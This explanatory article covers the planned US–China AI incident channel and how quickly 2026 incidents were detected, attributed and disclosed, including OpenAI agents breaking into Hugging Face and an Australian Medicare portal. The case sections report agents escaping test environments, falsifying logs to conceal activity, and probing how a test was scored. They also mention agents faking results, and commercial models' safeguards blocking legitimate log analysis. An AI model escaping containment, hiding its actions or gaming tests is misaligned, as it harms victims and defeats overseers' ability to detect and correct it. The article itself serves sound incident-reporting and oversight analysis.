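# AI incident reporting and government-to-government crisis channels

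## Background: AI incident reports and the US–China incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel through which either government could warn the other of serious AI incidents. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour causes harm. Governments learn of most incidents from the companies that build the systems. Each government can therefore share only what companies have told it or what it has found out for itself, so the reporting rules inside each country matter at least as much as the channel itself.

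### Two texts of one agreement

The agreement came out of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington of 23 to 25 September, after which each government published its own list of results. The two lists describe the AI agreement in nearly the same words but use different terms for the incidents it covers. In the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in The Korea Times's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence. In the Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the channel is for "AI incidents" and is the seventh of eight items.

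Both governments also announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of the technology, which Washington called the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing called the "AI Dialogue". Washington described the dialogue as established and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". Beijing said the two sides had agreed to establish it and put the next exchange "in November 2026". Both governments said they had agreed to establish the incident channel, but neither claimed that it existed yet.

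The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" (SI) as a synonym for AI. The Korea Times reports that President Trump wants all US documents to use the term because "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", and VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, explains SI to its readers as what people commonly call AI. AI researchers usually use the word to mean a system that far outperforms people at almost everything, and by that definition a channel for SI incidents might have had no incidents to cover in 2026. The two texts probably cover the same systems as long as the administration keeps treating the words as synonyms.

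It is less clear whether the leaders agreed on the word at all. The White House announced that they had, and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. The Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account. In a statement on 26 September, carried by the Guangzhou newspaper app 羊城派 as *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), the ministry said it "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording", in the translation Mint printed in *US-China AI hotline?*. The matter is minor, but the two governments gave different impressions of the same conversation within days, and they would need to understand a message about a cyberattack in progress the same way.

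Neither text defines an incident. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether the word covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA he expected the two sides to concentrate on events with grave physical or economic consequences, such as an AI system disabling a hospital in an unintended cyberattack. His colleague Melanie Sisson told VOA that incidents include both accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. Her definition would cover a research accident that stayed in the laboratory and hurt nobody, which would fall outside the focus Chan expected.

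The texts also do not specify who would staff the channel. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026), a short report of 17 November from a minor business site, noted that public statements left open both this and what would happen after an alert. The second omission may be more serious. A warning could oblige the receiving government to acknowledge it, to investigate, or to hold back from retaliation for some period, or it could create no obligation at all. A government that does not know which response to expect has less reason to send the warning.

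### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Official US–China talks on AI began under President Biden. Fudan University, in Shanghai, traces them to the San Francisco summit of November 2023, where the two presidents agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. The first round took place in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories judged its outcomes modest in *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). After the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met the senior Chinese diplomat Wang Yi in Beijing in August 2024, a Chinese press release indicated that a second round was planned, as the newsletter Geopolitechs reported in *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024). The next clear record of talks is from July 2026, when the Washington Examiner, citing Reuters, reported a planned meeting in *US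 and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) and described it as the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration.

The two governments decided to resume talks at the Beijing summit in May 2026, and again they described the result differently. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had made no formal announcement when Geopolitechs published *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, though Trump and his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had more or less confirmed it in interviews. Both governments were then worried about misuse by outsiders, and the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) named terrorists and criminal gangs.

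Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, four days before the Washington summit. The negotiation was mainly about trade but also covered AI; China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" during economic consultations. According to *中美同意建立AI对话机制*, in Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao, they discussed a mechanism for notifying each other of major AI incidents that rise to the level of national security. Neither published text includes this loose threshold; both say only that the channel is for "incidents". The public documents do not explain why. The negotiators may have dropped the threshold because they could not agree on it, or because a list of summit results has no room for qualifications.

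American officials announced the plan for an incident line before the presidents met, and for a short time nothing else had been announced. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, described the summit as having ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments published their lists within a day. On 28 September a foreign reporter suggested to Guo Jiakun that the new arrangement looked more like Washington's idea than Beijing's. Guo answered that China still regarded the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI and was also willing to talk to the United States directly, according to *中美AI對話* on udn, a site owned by a Taiwanese newspaper group. Trump said that he did not want to "integrate" AI development with China, Lianhe Zaobao reported. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official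 now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the September result might already be close to the most the relationship can bear, according to VOA.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent declared the new dialogue launched, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as The Straits Times quoted him. According to EconoTimes's summary, he thought either side should be able to use the channel to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. This is the nearest thing to an official description of the channel's purpose. If each government warns about its own country's models, it has to know what those models are doing, including inside private companies. The wording also leaves unclear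 who should give the warning in some cases, such as when criminals in a third country run an openly released Chinese model on rented American servers to attack a bank in Shanghai.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, which displeased two Chinese ministries. According to the Chinese account in Global Times (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it always under human control. That account does not mention the incident channel. Bessent afterwards told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with SI. VOA reported the remark and added that no written statement released after the talks included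 it.

*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet udn, gave 27 November as the date of the next round of the dialogue, without attributing the date to a named official. It described preparations as under way within the trade-consultation mechanism, with the agenda and list of participants under discussion. A photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion column of 24 November, still placed the next dialogue in that month. This fits a date after Shenzhen, though the caption may simply repeat the September announcement. News searches found no report of the round taking place or of its results. This is only weak evidence that it did not happen, since the two governments could have met without publicity.

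As of December 2026, the channel consists of a commitment by two presidents and a sentence or two from a Treasury Secretary. No known public document specifies an office, telephone number, message format or opening date for it. The channel is separate from the two countries' work on military crisis communication. Xinhua mentions a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the armed forces, and their working group on the subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). An AI incident that looked like a military attack could plausibly belong to either track, and the published texts contain no rule for choosing between them.

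### What the words mean

Discussion of the channel mixes together several activities that different people carry out under different rules. A hypothetical example can show how they differ. An American company is testing an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks online by itself, and the agent gets out of the test environment and into the network of a hospital in Chengdu.

| Term | Meaning | In the hospital case |
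| --- | --- | --- |
| AI incident | An event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour causes harm | The agent deletes appointment records and the hospital cancels operations |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | The agent finds an administrator's password, and an engineer stops the test before the agent uses it |
| Incident report | An account of an incident that a company or person gives to an authority in its own country, by duty or voluntarily | The company writes to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main technical contact with leading AI developers |
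| Notification | A message about an incident from one government to another | Washington tells Beijing that the intrusion came from a company's test |
| Information sharing | An exchange of knowledge that no particular emergency prompts | Months later, officials compare methods of testing whether agents can escape |
| Incident response | The work of stopping the harm and repairing the damage | The company revokes the agent's access; the hospital disconnects its servers and restores the records |

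The September agreement covers two of these, information sharing through the dialogue and notification through the channel. Incident reports remain a domestic matter for each country. The agreement contains nothing about response, which is the same gap as the one over "what happens after an alert."

Laws define an incident differently, and several disputes about reporting are really about that definition. Near misses are the hardest case for a channel between governments, because the two governments may classify the same event differently. In the version where the engineer stops the test in time, nothing happened as far as the company is concerned. But competent security staff at the hospital would have a record of an unknown foreign program hunting for administrator passwords in a Chinese medical network, and that record would look much the same if an intelligence service had sent the program.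 The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, in a passage that The Straits Times quotes, that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The newsletter AI Safety in China summarised a Chinese scholar's similar warning that others could misread a malfunctioning system as a deliberate attack. A domestic regulator can reasonably let many near misses go unreported, but for a government worried about accidental conflict, some of them are the events most worth a message to the other side.

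A legislature can compel a company to report an incident, but it can't compel a foreign government to notify it of one. A company's report can include trade secrets if the law protects them, whereas officials notifying another government will want to remove anything that helps a rival. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Someone will therefore have to rewrite the report a company sends to Washington before it goes to Beijing, which takes time and judgement.

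### The steps a warning must pass

Six things have to happen after the agent enters the hospital's network before someone in China can use an American warning.

1. **Detection.** Somebody notices, whether the developer, the hospital or a third party. The agents themselves can make this harder: the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, as VOA recounts from Reuters.
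2. **Attribution.** Somebody establishes which system caused the event, and which person, company or state stands behind it. The hospital may see only an address at a cloud provider. The developer can match that address to its own test, provided that it thinks to look.
3. **Domestic report.** The company tells an authority in its own country. Triolo put this first among the preconditions: both governments would need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents.
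4. **Decision to notify.** Officials judge whether the event is grave enough to tell the other government, and someone with the authority to approve a message approves it. Triolo's second precondition, an agreed threshold, belongs here.
5. **Transmission.** The message goes out over a line that works at that hour, in a form that the other side can read and recognise as genuine.
6. **Receipt by someone who can act.** The person who opens the message understands it and can reach whoever controls the hospital's network or, in a worse case, whoever is considering retaliation. Sisson thought that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach the two leaders quickly.

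Each step depends on the earlier ones, so officials cannot decide about an event that no company has reported, and a duty officer in Beijing cannot act on a message that nobody sent. The chance that a usable warning arrives is the product *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₆, where *p*₁ is the chance that the first step succeeds and each later *p* is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones have. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the figures here are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. If each of the six steps works 90 per cent of the time, a warning arrives 53 per cent of the time. Perfecting step five, the line itself, raises that only to 59 per cent. If companies instead report one serious incident in five and every other step works 95 per cent of the time, the warning arrives in about 15 per cent of cases, and improving the other steps cannot raise that above 20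 per cent.

The six delays add up, whereas the probabilities multiply, but the result is much the same. If the Chinese authorities will conclude within a day that a foreign state attacked the hospital, the delays must total less than a day. If the company spends a week on its report, sending the message across the Pacific in a second doesn't help.

Attribution can fail without anyone noticing. When most of the other steps fail, no message is sent, but a mistaken attribution leads a government to send a confident message that is wrong. For instance, it might assure the other government that the intrusion was a company's accident when in fact a criminal had stolen the model. The other government will remember that message when it judges the next one.

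The chain is a simplification, and its steps can happen out of order. A company may report before it knows which of its systems was responsible, and a cautious government could send a first notice that admits this is still unknown. Some steps can also be skipped. An intelligence agency may spot the event without a company's report, or the company may publish an account that both governments read at the same time, but nobody can plan on either happening.

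The most common variation may be that the victim notices the incident first. The hospital calls the police, the police call Beijing, and Beijing uses the channel to ask Washington whether the AI system is American. The published texts do not rule out such questions. To answer, officials in Washington need an attribution and a company's report, just as they would to send a warning, while a suspicious government waits for their reply.

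The September agreement addresses the fifth step and, once each side names an office, part of the sixth. The other four depend on domestic institutions. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written after the May summit, says that presidents create "a channel rather than a process" when they endorse such an arrangement without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise follow-through.

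## When the AI incidents of 2026 were detected, attributed and disclosed

Several American developers disclosed in 2026 that their AI models had got into other organisations' computers during training or testing. The dates show how long the first steps of a warning take. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took nine days to work out that its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The Australian government waited 83 days for an email about a break-in at Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The dates are less exact for two other cases, involving Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models.

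### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts models and datasets that AI developers share. In July, while OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack, agents running on those models left the test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. In its technical report, published on 26 August, OpenAI dates the intrusion to 11–13 July.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion and announced it on Thursday 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents and mentions a report to law enforcement. The company did not know which model powered the agents, but thought the attacker might have bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used a model that anyone can download. According to Tom's Hardware, co-founder Thomas Wolf told the Wall Street Journal that the intruder had browsed cybersecurity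 datasets and had not looked for anything a human attacker could sell. This behaviour suggested something about the motive but did not identify who owned the agents.

The day of detection is uncertain. Hugging Face wrote on the Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests 13 July at the earliest. But Tom's Hardware, citing the Journal, reported that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on 13 July, as OpenAI's dates imply, Hugging Face would have detected it on 11 July.

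On 17 July OpenAI, not yet suspecting that it was the source of the attack, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert about odd activity on OpenAI's internal research systems. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and began to stop the test runs about five and a half hours after the alert, but they still had not connected it to Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in its response to the attack, and that its own investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) says his favourite detail of the affair is that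 OpenAI discovered it was the attacker while asking Hugging Face for help.

OpenAI told the public on 21 July that its models were behind the breach of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The two companies' announcements were five days apart. On 28 July, a week after disclosing its role, OpenAI (2026) updated its announcement to add that the agents had also used accounts on four other services.

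OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet when it should not have and exchange messages with other agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of an internal server. They shut the server down, and the tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the intrusion began. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the messages between agents.

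Staff received an alert on 27 June, fourteen days before the intrusion, but let the test continue, so the failure at that point was more one of judgement than of equipment. OpenAI maintains that the monitoring it has since installed would have paged its security staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but another change seems more relevant to the June failure. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity that triggered a severe alert if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

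### The Medicare portal

An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a Medicare statistics portal at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved non-public data. Some accounts use the US date, 18 June. Nobody in Australia noticed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November.

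OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. At 2.42 am on 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, where staff saw the message almost 36 hours later. They began checking the reported weakness after the weekend and confirmed it on 15 September. That day they also rated the incident low-impact, informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. The responsible minister's advisers learned of the incident on 17 September. The prime minister's office and the government's own AI Safety Institute learned of it on 19 September, nine days after the email.

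Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach from New York on 24 September, Australian time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay and promised that the investigation would examine why government systems had not detected the intrusion.

The public announcement came 97 days after the break-in. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and the company then knew about it for at least 29 days before Australia did. The news took nine days to get from an agency inbox to the prime minister's office and another five to reach the public. If OpenAI had written to Australia on 12 August and the Australian side had moved at the same pace, the prime minister's office would have heard on 21 August, still 63 days after the break-in.

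Part of the last delay suited the victim, because the Australian government wanted to be ready before the news broke. On 18 September a ministerial staffer read that OpenAI had disclosed six incidents overseas and asked whether the Medicare case would be next. The agency's head of information security, Garrett McDonald, replied that day that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent. A government that has just learned of an embarrassing breach may have its own reasons to delay disclosure, even when a foreign company caused the breach.

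### The Anthropic and Gemini cases

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency reported the disclosure in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest breach was in April, between 91 and 120 days before the disclosure. It is not known when Anthropic recognised that its models were responsible, or when it told the three organisations.

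Meta disclosed a similar escape at about the same time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The timing suggests that other companies reviewed their own records because of OpenAI's announcement, though the dates alone cannot prove it. At an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, testified that his company knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites.

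The Gemini case has the fewest known dates. The breaches happened during tests in May and were confirmed in September, 93 to 152 days later. It is not known who first noticed them, when Google understood what had happened, or when it told anyone outside the company.

### Where the days went

The table counts days from the start of each incident unless a row gives another starting point. A range or a limit means one end of the interval has no exact date.

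| | Hugging Face | Medicare | Anthropic | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 11 July | 19 June | April | May |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | OpenAI | unknown | unknown |
| Days until someone noticed | 0–4 | up to 54 | unknown | unknown |
| Days until the developer knew that its own system was responsible | 9 | up to 54 | unknown | unknown |
| Days from that knowledge until the developer told the victim | 0 | 29 or more | unknown | unknown |
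| Days until any government heard | up to 5, from the victim | 83, from the developer | unknown | unknown |
| Days until the developer told the US government | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Days until the public heard who was responsible | 10 | 97 | 91–120 | 93–152 |

Three of the four incidents took about three months or longer to become public. The fourth, in which the victim caught the intruder, became public sooner.

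Whether detection or attribution is slower depends on who finds the incident. Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days but could not tell where it came from, because the agents had worked through other companies' services. OpenAI's staff took up to 54 days to find the Medicare break-in, but then knew its source because they were reading the company's own records. A foreign government that discovers an intruder in its hospitals will, like Hugging Face, know early that something is wrong but depend on someone else to explain what.

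Evidence of the Medicare break-in was in OpenAI's logs from the day it happened, but nobody had read it. The company found it while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after the Hugging Face revelations. By October the review covered around 50 petabytes of data, and OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models read it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. With that much data, a developer can have evidence of an incident for weeks without any employee knowing. The victim's logs hadn't led to the breach being discovered either. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the October hearing that Australia might never have discovered it without the company's email.

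Hugging Face first tried to analyze its logs with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own machines and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task it would normally have expected to take days.

OpenAI knew about the Medicare incident at least 29 days before Australia did because it was reviewing the incident internally. Kwon told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes his conclusion that "it is better to inform, even with partial information." OpenAI had told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. The most visible difference is that Hugging Face had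 already announced the attack and was in contact with OpenAI about stolen credentials that day, while nobody outside OpenAI was asking about the Medicare incident. Two cases can't prove that outside pressure explains the difference in speed, but disclosure under a rule that relies on developers to volunteer what only they know will probably be closer to the Medicare pace.

OpenAI also had no agreed recipient for its warning. It sent the warning to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public, an inbox the agency checked once a day. Nine days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in person, and the breach did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays Guardian Australia. Neither the inbox nor the meeting was a channel for reporting AI incidents. Kwon conceded that OpenAI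 should have gone through channels that reach several parts of government. It was no clearer where OpenAI should report at home. California's emergency services office, which receives reports under the state's frontier AI law, judged that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

Outside contractors can add another delay. When a developer hires a firm to run its tests, the contractor holds the first record of anything that goes wrong, and the developer learns of it only if the contractor notices and reports it. If the contract doesn't settle who warns the victim, each company can assume the other has done it. It is unknown how much of the Anthropic and Gemini intervals this explains.

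### What the outside investigators received

OpenAI let outsiders examine part of the Hugging Face case. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice with more data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. The researchers received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning and a copy of the message board the agents had used to communicate, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not run the model chiefly responsible, and had to ask for data because they had no direct access to OpenAI's systems.

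OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, all about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they concealed it, how they cooperated, and whether the test itself encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, and it limited verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators state that the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no fee but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. They admit that, while drafting, they kept in mind that the report could discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

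Their findings changed the public account. In July OpenAI had described models that broke into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to a test. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack, and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's own report, published the same day, also contained a few new items, including the dismissed alert of 27 June. That alert does not appear in the timeline that Willison drew from the company's conference talk three weeks earlier. These corrections came 36 days after OpenAI's announcement, so a government deciding in July whether to warn another would have had only the earlier account.

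The dates in the investigation are also approximate. The transcripts gave only rough start and end times for each agent, so the investigators had to estimate when individual actions took place. As a check, OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 of them. There was too much text for people to read in six days, so the team used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, for most of the reading. The investigators found errors in the model's work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

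The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident, including its investigation process, safeguards and remedies. As a result, no independent party has published an examination of why the alert of 27 June led to nothing, or of what OpenAI's staff knew between then and 20 July. Hugging Face can confirm its own exchanges with the company, but the rest of the timeline depends on OpenAI's account. That account is somewhat more credible because much of it is unflattering to the company.

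### Incidents nobody has found

The table above includes only incidents that somebody has found. If an agent entered a government network in June 2026 and nobody had noticed by December, the incident would be missing from the table, even though its detection delay would already be longer than any listed. The known delays are therefore probably shorter than those across all incidents. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and it is extending its review back to November 2025. METR alone had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Many of those may have harmed nobody outside the company, but the four cases above are still a small selection, limited to those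 that became news.

The three developers behind the four cases are American companies, and each incident began as a test or a training run that went wrong. No government had to decide whether a rival state had attacked it. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, believes that the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. Two governments would then have been suspicious of each other during the five days between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's. A crisis might shorten such delays, since a developer will search its logs faster if the White House calls. It could also lengthen them, because lawyers and intelligence agencies would want to approve every sentence of a disclosure, and a company might fear being blamed for a conflict. Australia is a close American ally and was dealing with an apologetic company, but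 the news still took nine days to get from an inbox to its prime minister's office.

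## What a report must contain for its recipient to act

OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal gave Services Australia enough information to find and confirm the weakness. The break-in was almost three months old by then, so a few more days of delay probably did little harm. If the agent had still been active in the portal, Services Australia would have needed a shorter and much earlier report, mostly about what was happening at that moment.

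### Learning from many incidents, or responding to one

A government facing an intrusion in progress wants a report on that event in time to limit the damage. Most people who design reporting systems want to learn from many failures instead. They gather accounts, look for common causes and pass on the lessons, which takes months or years.

A report written for learning loses little by waiting for the facts, because the causes it identifies will still hold months later. An urgent report loses value every hour the harm continues, even if it becomes more accurate. This difference in timing also affects what each report should contain. An analyst comparing hundreds of failures wants information on causes, training data and safeguards, sorted into fixed categories. A duty officer wants to know what the system is doing now and how to stop it, and can wait for the root cause.

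The best recipient for reports meant to teach lessons may be a poor one for urgent reports. American aviation workers can report hazards and mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA does not regulate airlines, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists this among the reasons people trust the system. But an office with no power over anyone is a bad place to send a warning about an aircraft already in trouble. An urgent AI report likewise has to reach people who can get the affected network disconnected. Lessons also do the most good when the whole industry can read them, whereas an urgent report may describe a weakness that nobody has repaired yet, and publishing it would help the next attacker.

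Wei and Heim, who reviewed reporting in nine American industries from nuclear power to pesticides, distinguish learning from incidents from holding someone accountable for the harm. They found few systems that do both, because people stop volunteering reports if the reports get them fined. Their study excludes emergencies and crises, and most designs for AI incident reports also serve research and policy rather than emergency response. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes something closer to emergency response, in which developers would notify a government agency of incidents and the agency would then help change their security and safety procedures.

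Learning also requires a fair sample of incidents, which is hard to get. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children, warns that sudden events that make news or lead to legal action are more likely to be reported than harm that is private or builds up slowly. A rising count may mean that AI systems have become more harmful or only that more people use them, so *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) recommends estimating exposure and harm separately. A duty officer can ignore these problems but needs the one report at hand to be right, or at least to state clearly what is uncertain.

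### The contents of an urgent report

Suppose the American company whose agent escaped into the hospital in Chengdu has just found out and is writing to CAISI. CAISI's officials would need nine pieces of information, which fit on a page.

The report should name the system and its version, because other copies of the same agent may be running elsewhere. The hospital has never heard of the system, so the report should also include details the hospital can search for in its own records, such as server addresses, account names and times. Clues of this kind linked OpenAI to the Hugging Face attack. Some companies may struggle to supply them. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) read the published safety frameworks of eleven AI companies and found that only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's explicitly provide for tracing a system's output after it has left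 the company (downstream attribution), though companies may do more than they publish.

A description of what happened should separate observations from explanations. OpenAI correctly said in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but outside investigators later revised its explanation of why the agents did it.

The recipient also needs to know whether the incident is continuing, with "unknown" as a permitted answer, and what the system can still reach, which may be more than it has already damaged. The agent in the hospital may have deleted only appointment records, but if it holds an administrator's password it might also get into the pharmacy system, and staff who know that will disconnect different machines. If a form had required OpenAI to state on the first day what its agents could reach, someone might have looked sooner for the four other services they had used, or at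 least admitted that nobody knew the extent of their reach.

The report form needs more than one field for affected parties and countries. In this case, the victim is in China, the company is in the United States, and the agent might be working through a rented server in Singapore, so all three governments could help.

The company should list the steps it has taken to contain the incident and the obvious ones it has not. If it has halted the test but not yet revoked the agent's passwords, the recipient needs to know both. The report can also prevent well-meant mistakes, such as wiping a server that holds the only record of what the agent did.

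A report needs to show how certain each statement is. Sidhu and colleagues would require the writer of a first report to label every entry as known, estimated or unknown. It might help to add the source of each entry, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified logs. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that uncertainty in reporting them is unavoidable, whether about the cause, the extent of the harm or the technical details. If a form has no place to record uncertainty, people will guess or leave the field empty, and the recipient won't know which entries are guesses.

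A company that reports an incident in progress usually wants the recipient to do something, and it should say what. A specific request helps the recipient decide whom to alert, and the reply may give the company new information, as happened when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke stolen credentials.

Finally, the report must give the name and telephone number of someone who answers at night, knows the technical facts and is authorized to speak for the company. The recipient also needs someone on duty at night, because an inbox like the one at Services Australia is not enough.

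### A short alert first and a full account later

No company could supply all of this accurately in the first hour. Under staged reporting, a company sends a short alert as soon as it suspects a serious incident, then updates as it learns more, and finally a full account. The table gives an invented example of how the report on the hospital might develop.

| | First alert, 1 hour after discovery | Update, after 9 hours | Final account, after 6 weeks |
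| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System | Test agent (known); version unknown | Version confirmed; two more copies found and stopped | Version, instructions and test settings |
| What happened | Agent left the test network and entered a hospital's computers (known) | It deleted appointment records (known) | Full sequence of actions, with causes |
| Continuing? | Unknown | Stopped at 04:10 UTC (known) | No later activity found |
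| Can reach | The hospital's office network (estimated) | Also held a pharmacy password, with no sign of use (estimated) | Password never used (known) |
| Countries | United States, China | Singapore added, for a rented server | No others found |
| Containment | Test halted; passwords not yet revoked | Passwords revoked | Changes to the test network |
| Help requested | Disconnect the office network and keep its logs | Change the pharmacy password | None |
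| Contact | Duty engineer, by telephone | Same engineer and a deputy | Head of security |

Sidhu and colleagues recommend that the writer mark each report as initial, follow-up or final. The receiving body would give the initial report a number that links later ones to it, and the system would timestamp each report on arrival. Without this information, an official in another ministry could keep acting on the first version after it has been corrected.

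Wei and Heim think that phased reporting may suit the gravest AI incidents, because officials can decide early whether to respond while the company continues investigating. The European Commission takes the same approach in its draft reporting templates. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a company says little about causes at first and can leave the definitive root cause to the final report. However, the end date in the Commission's form could mislead an emergency team. The form asks for start, end and detection dates without defining them, so the "end" might be when engineers fixed the system or when the harm stopped. In Chengdu, the agent could be gone by 04:10 while surgeons go on cancelling operations for two days.

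OpenAI later said it had waited to warn Australia so that it could establish more of the facts. That is a respectable reason to wait if the law requires a complete report, but a much weaker one if the law requires only a single page and a company can answer "unknown".

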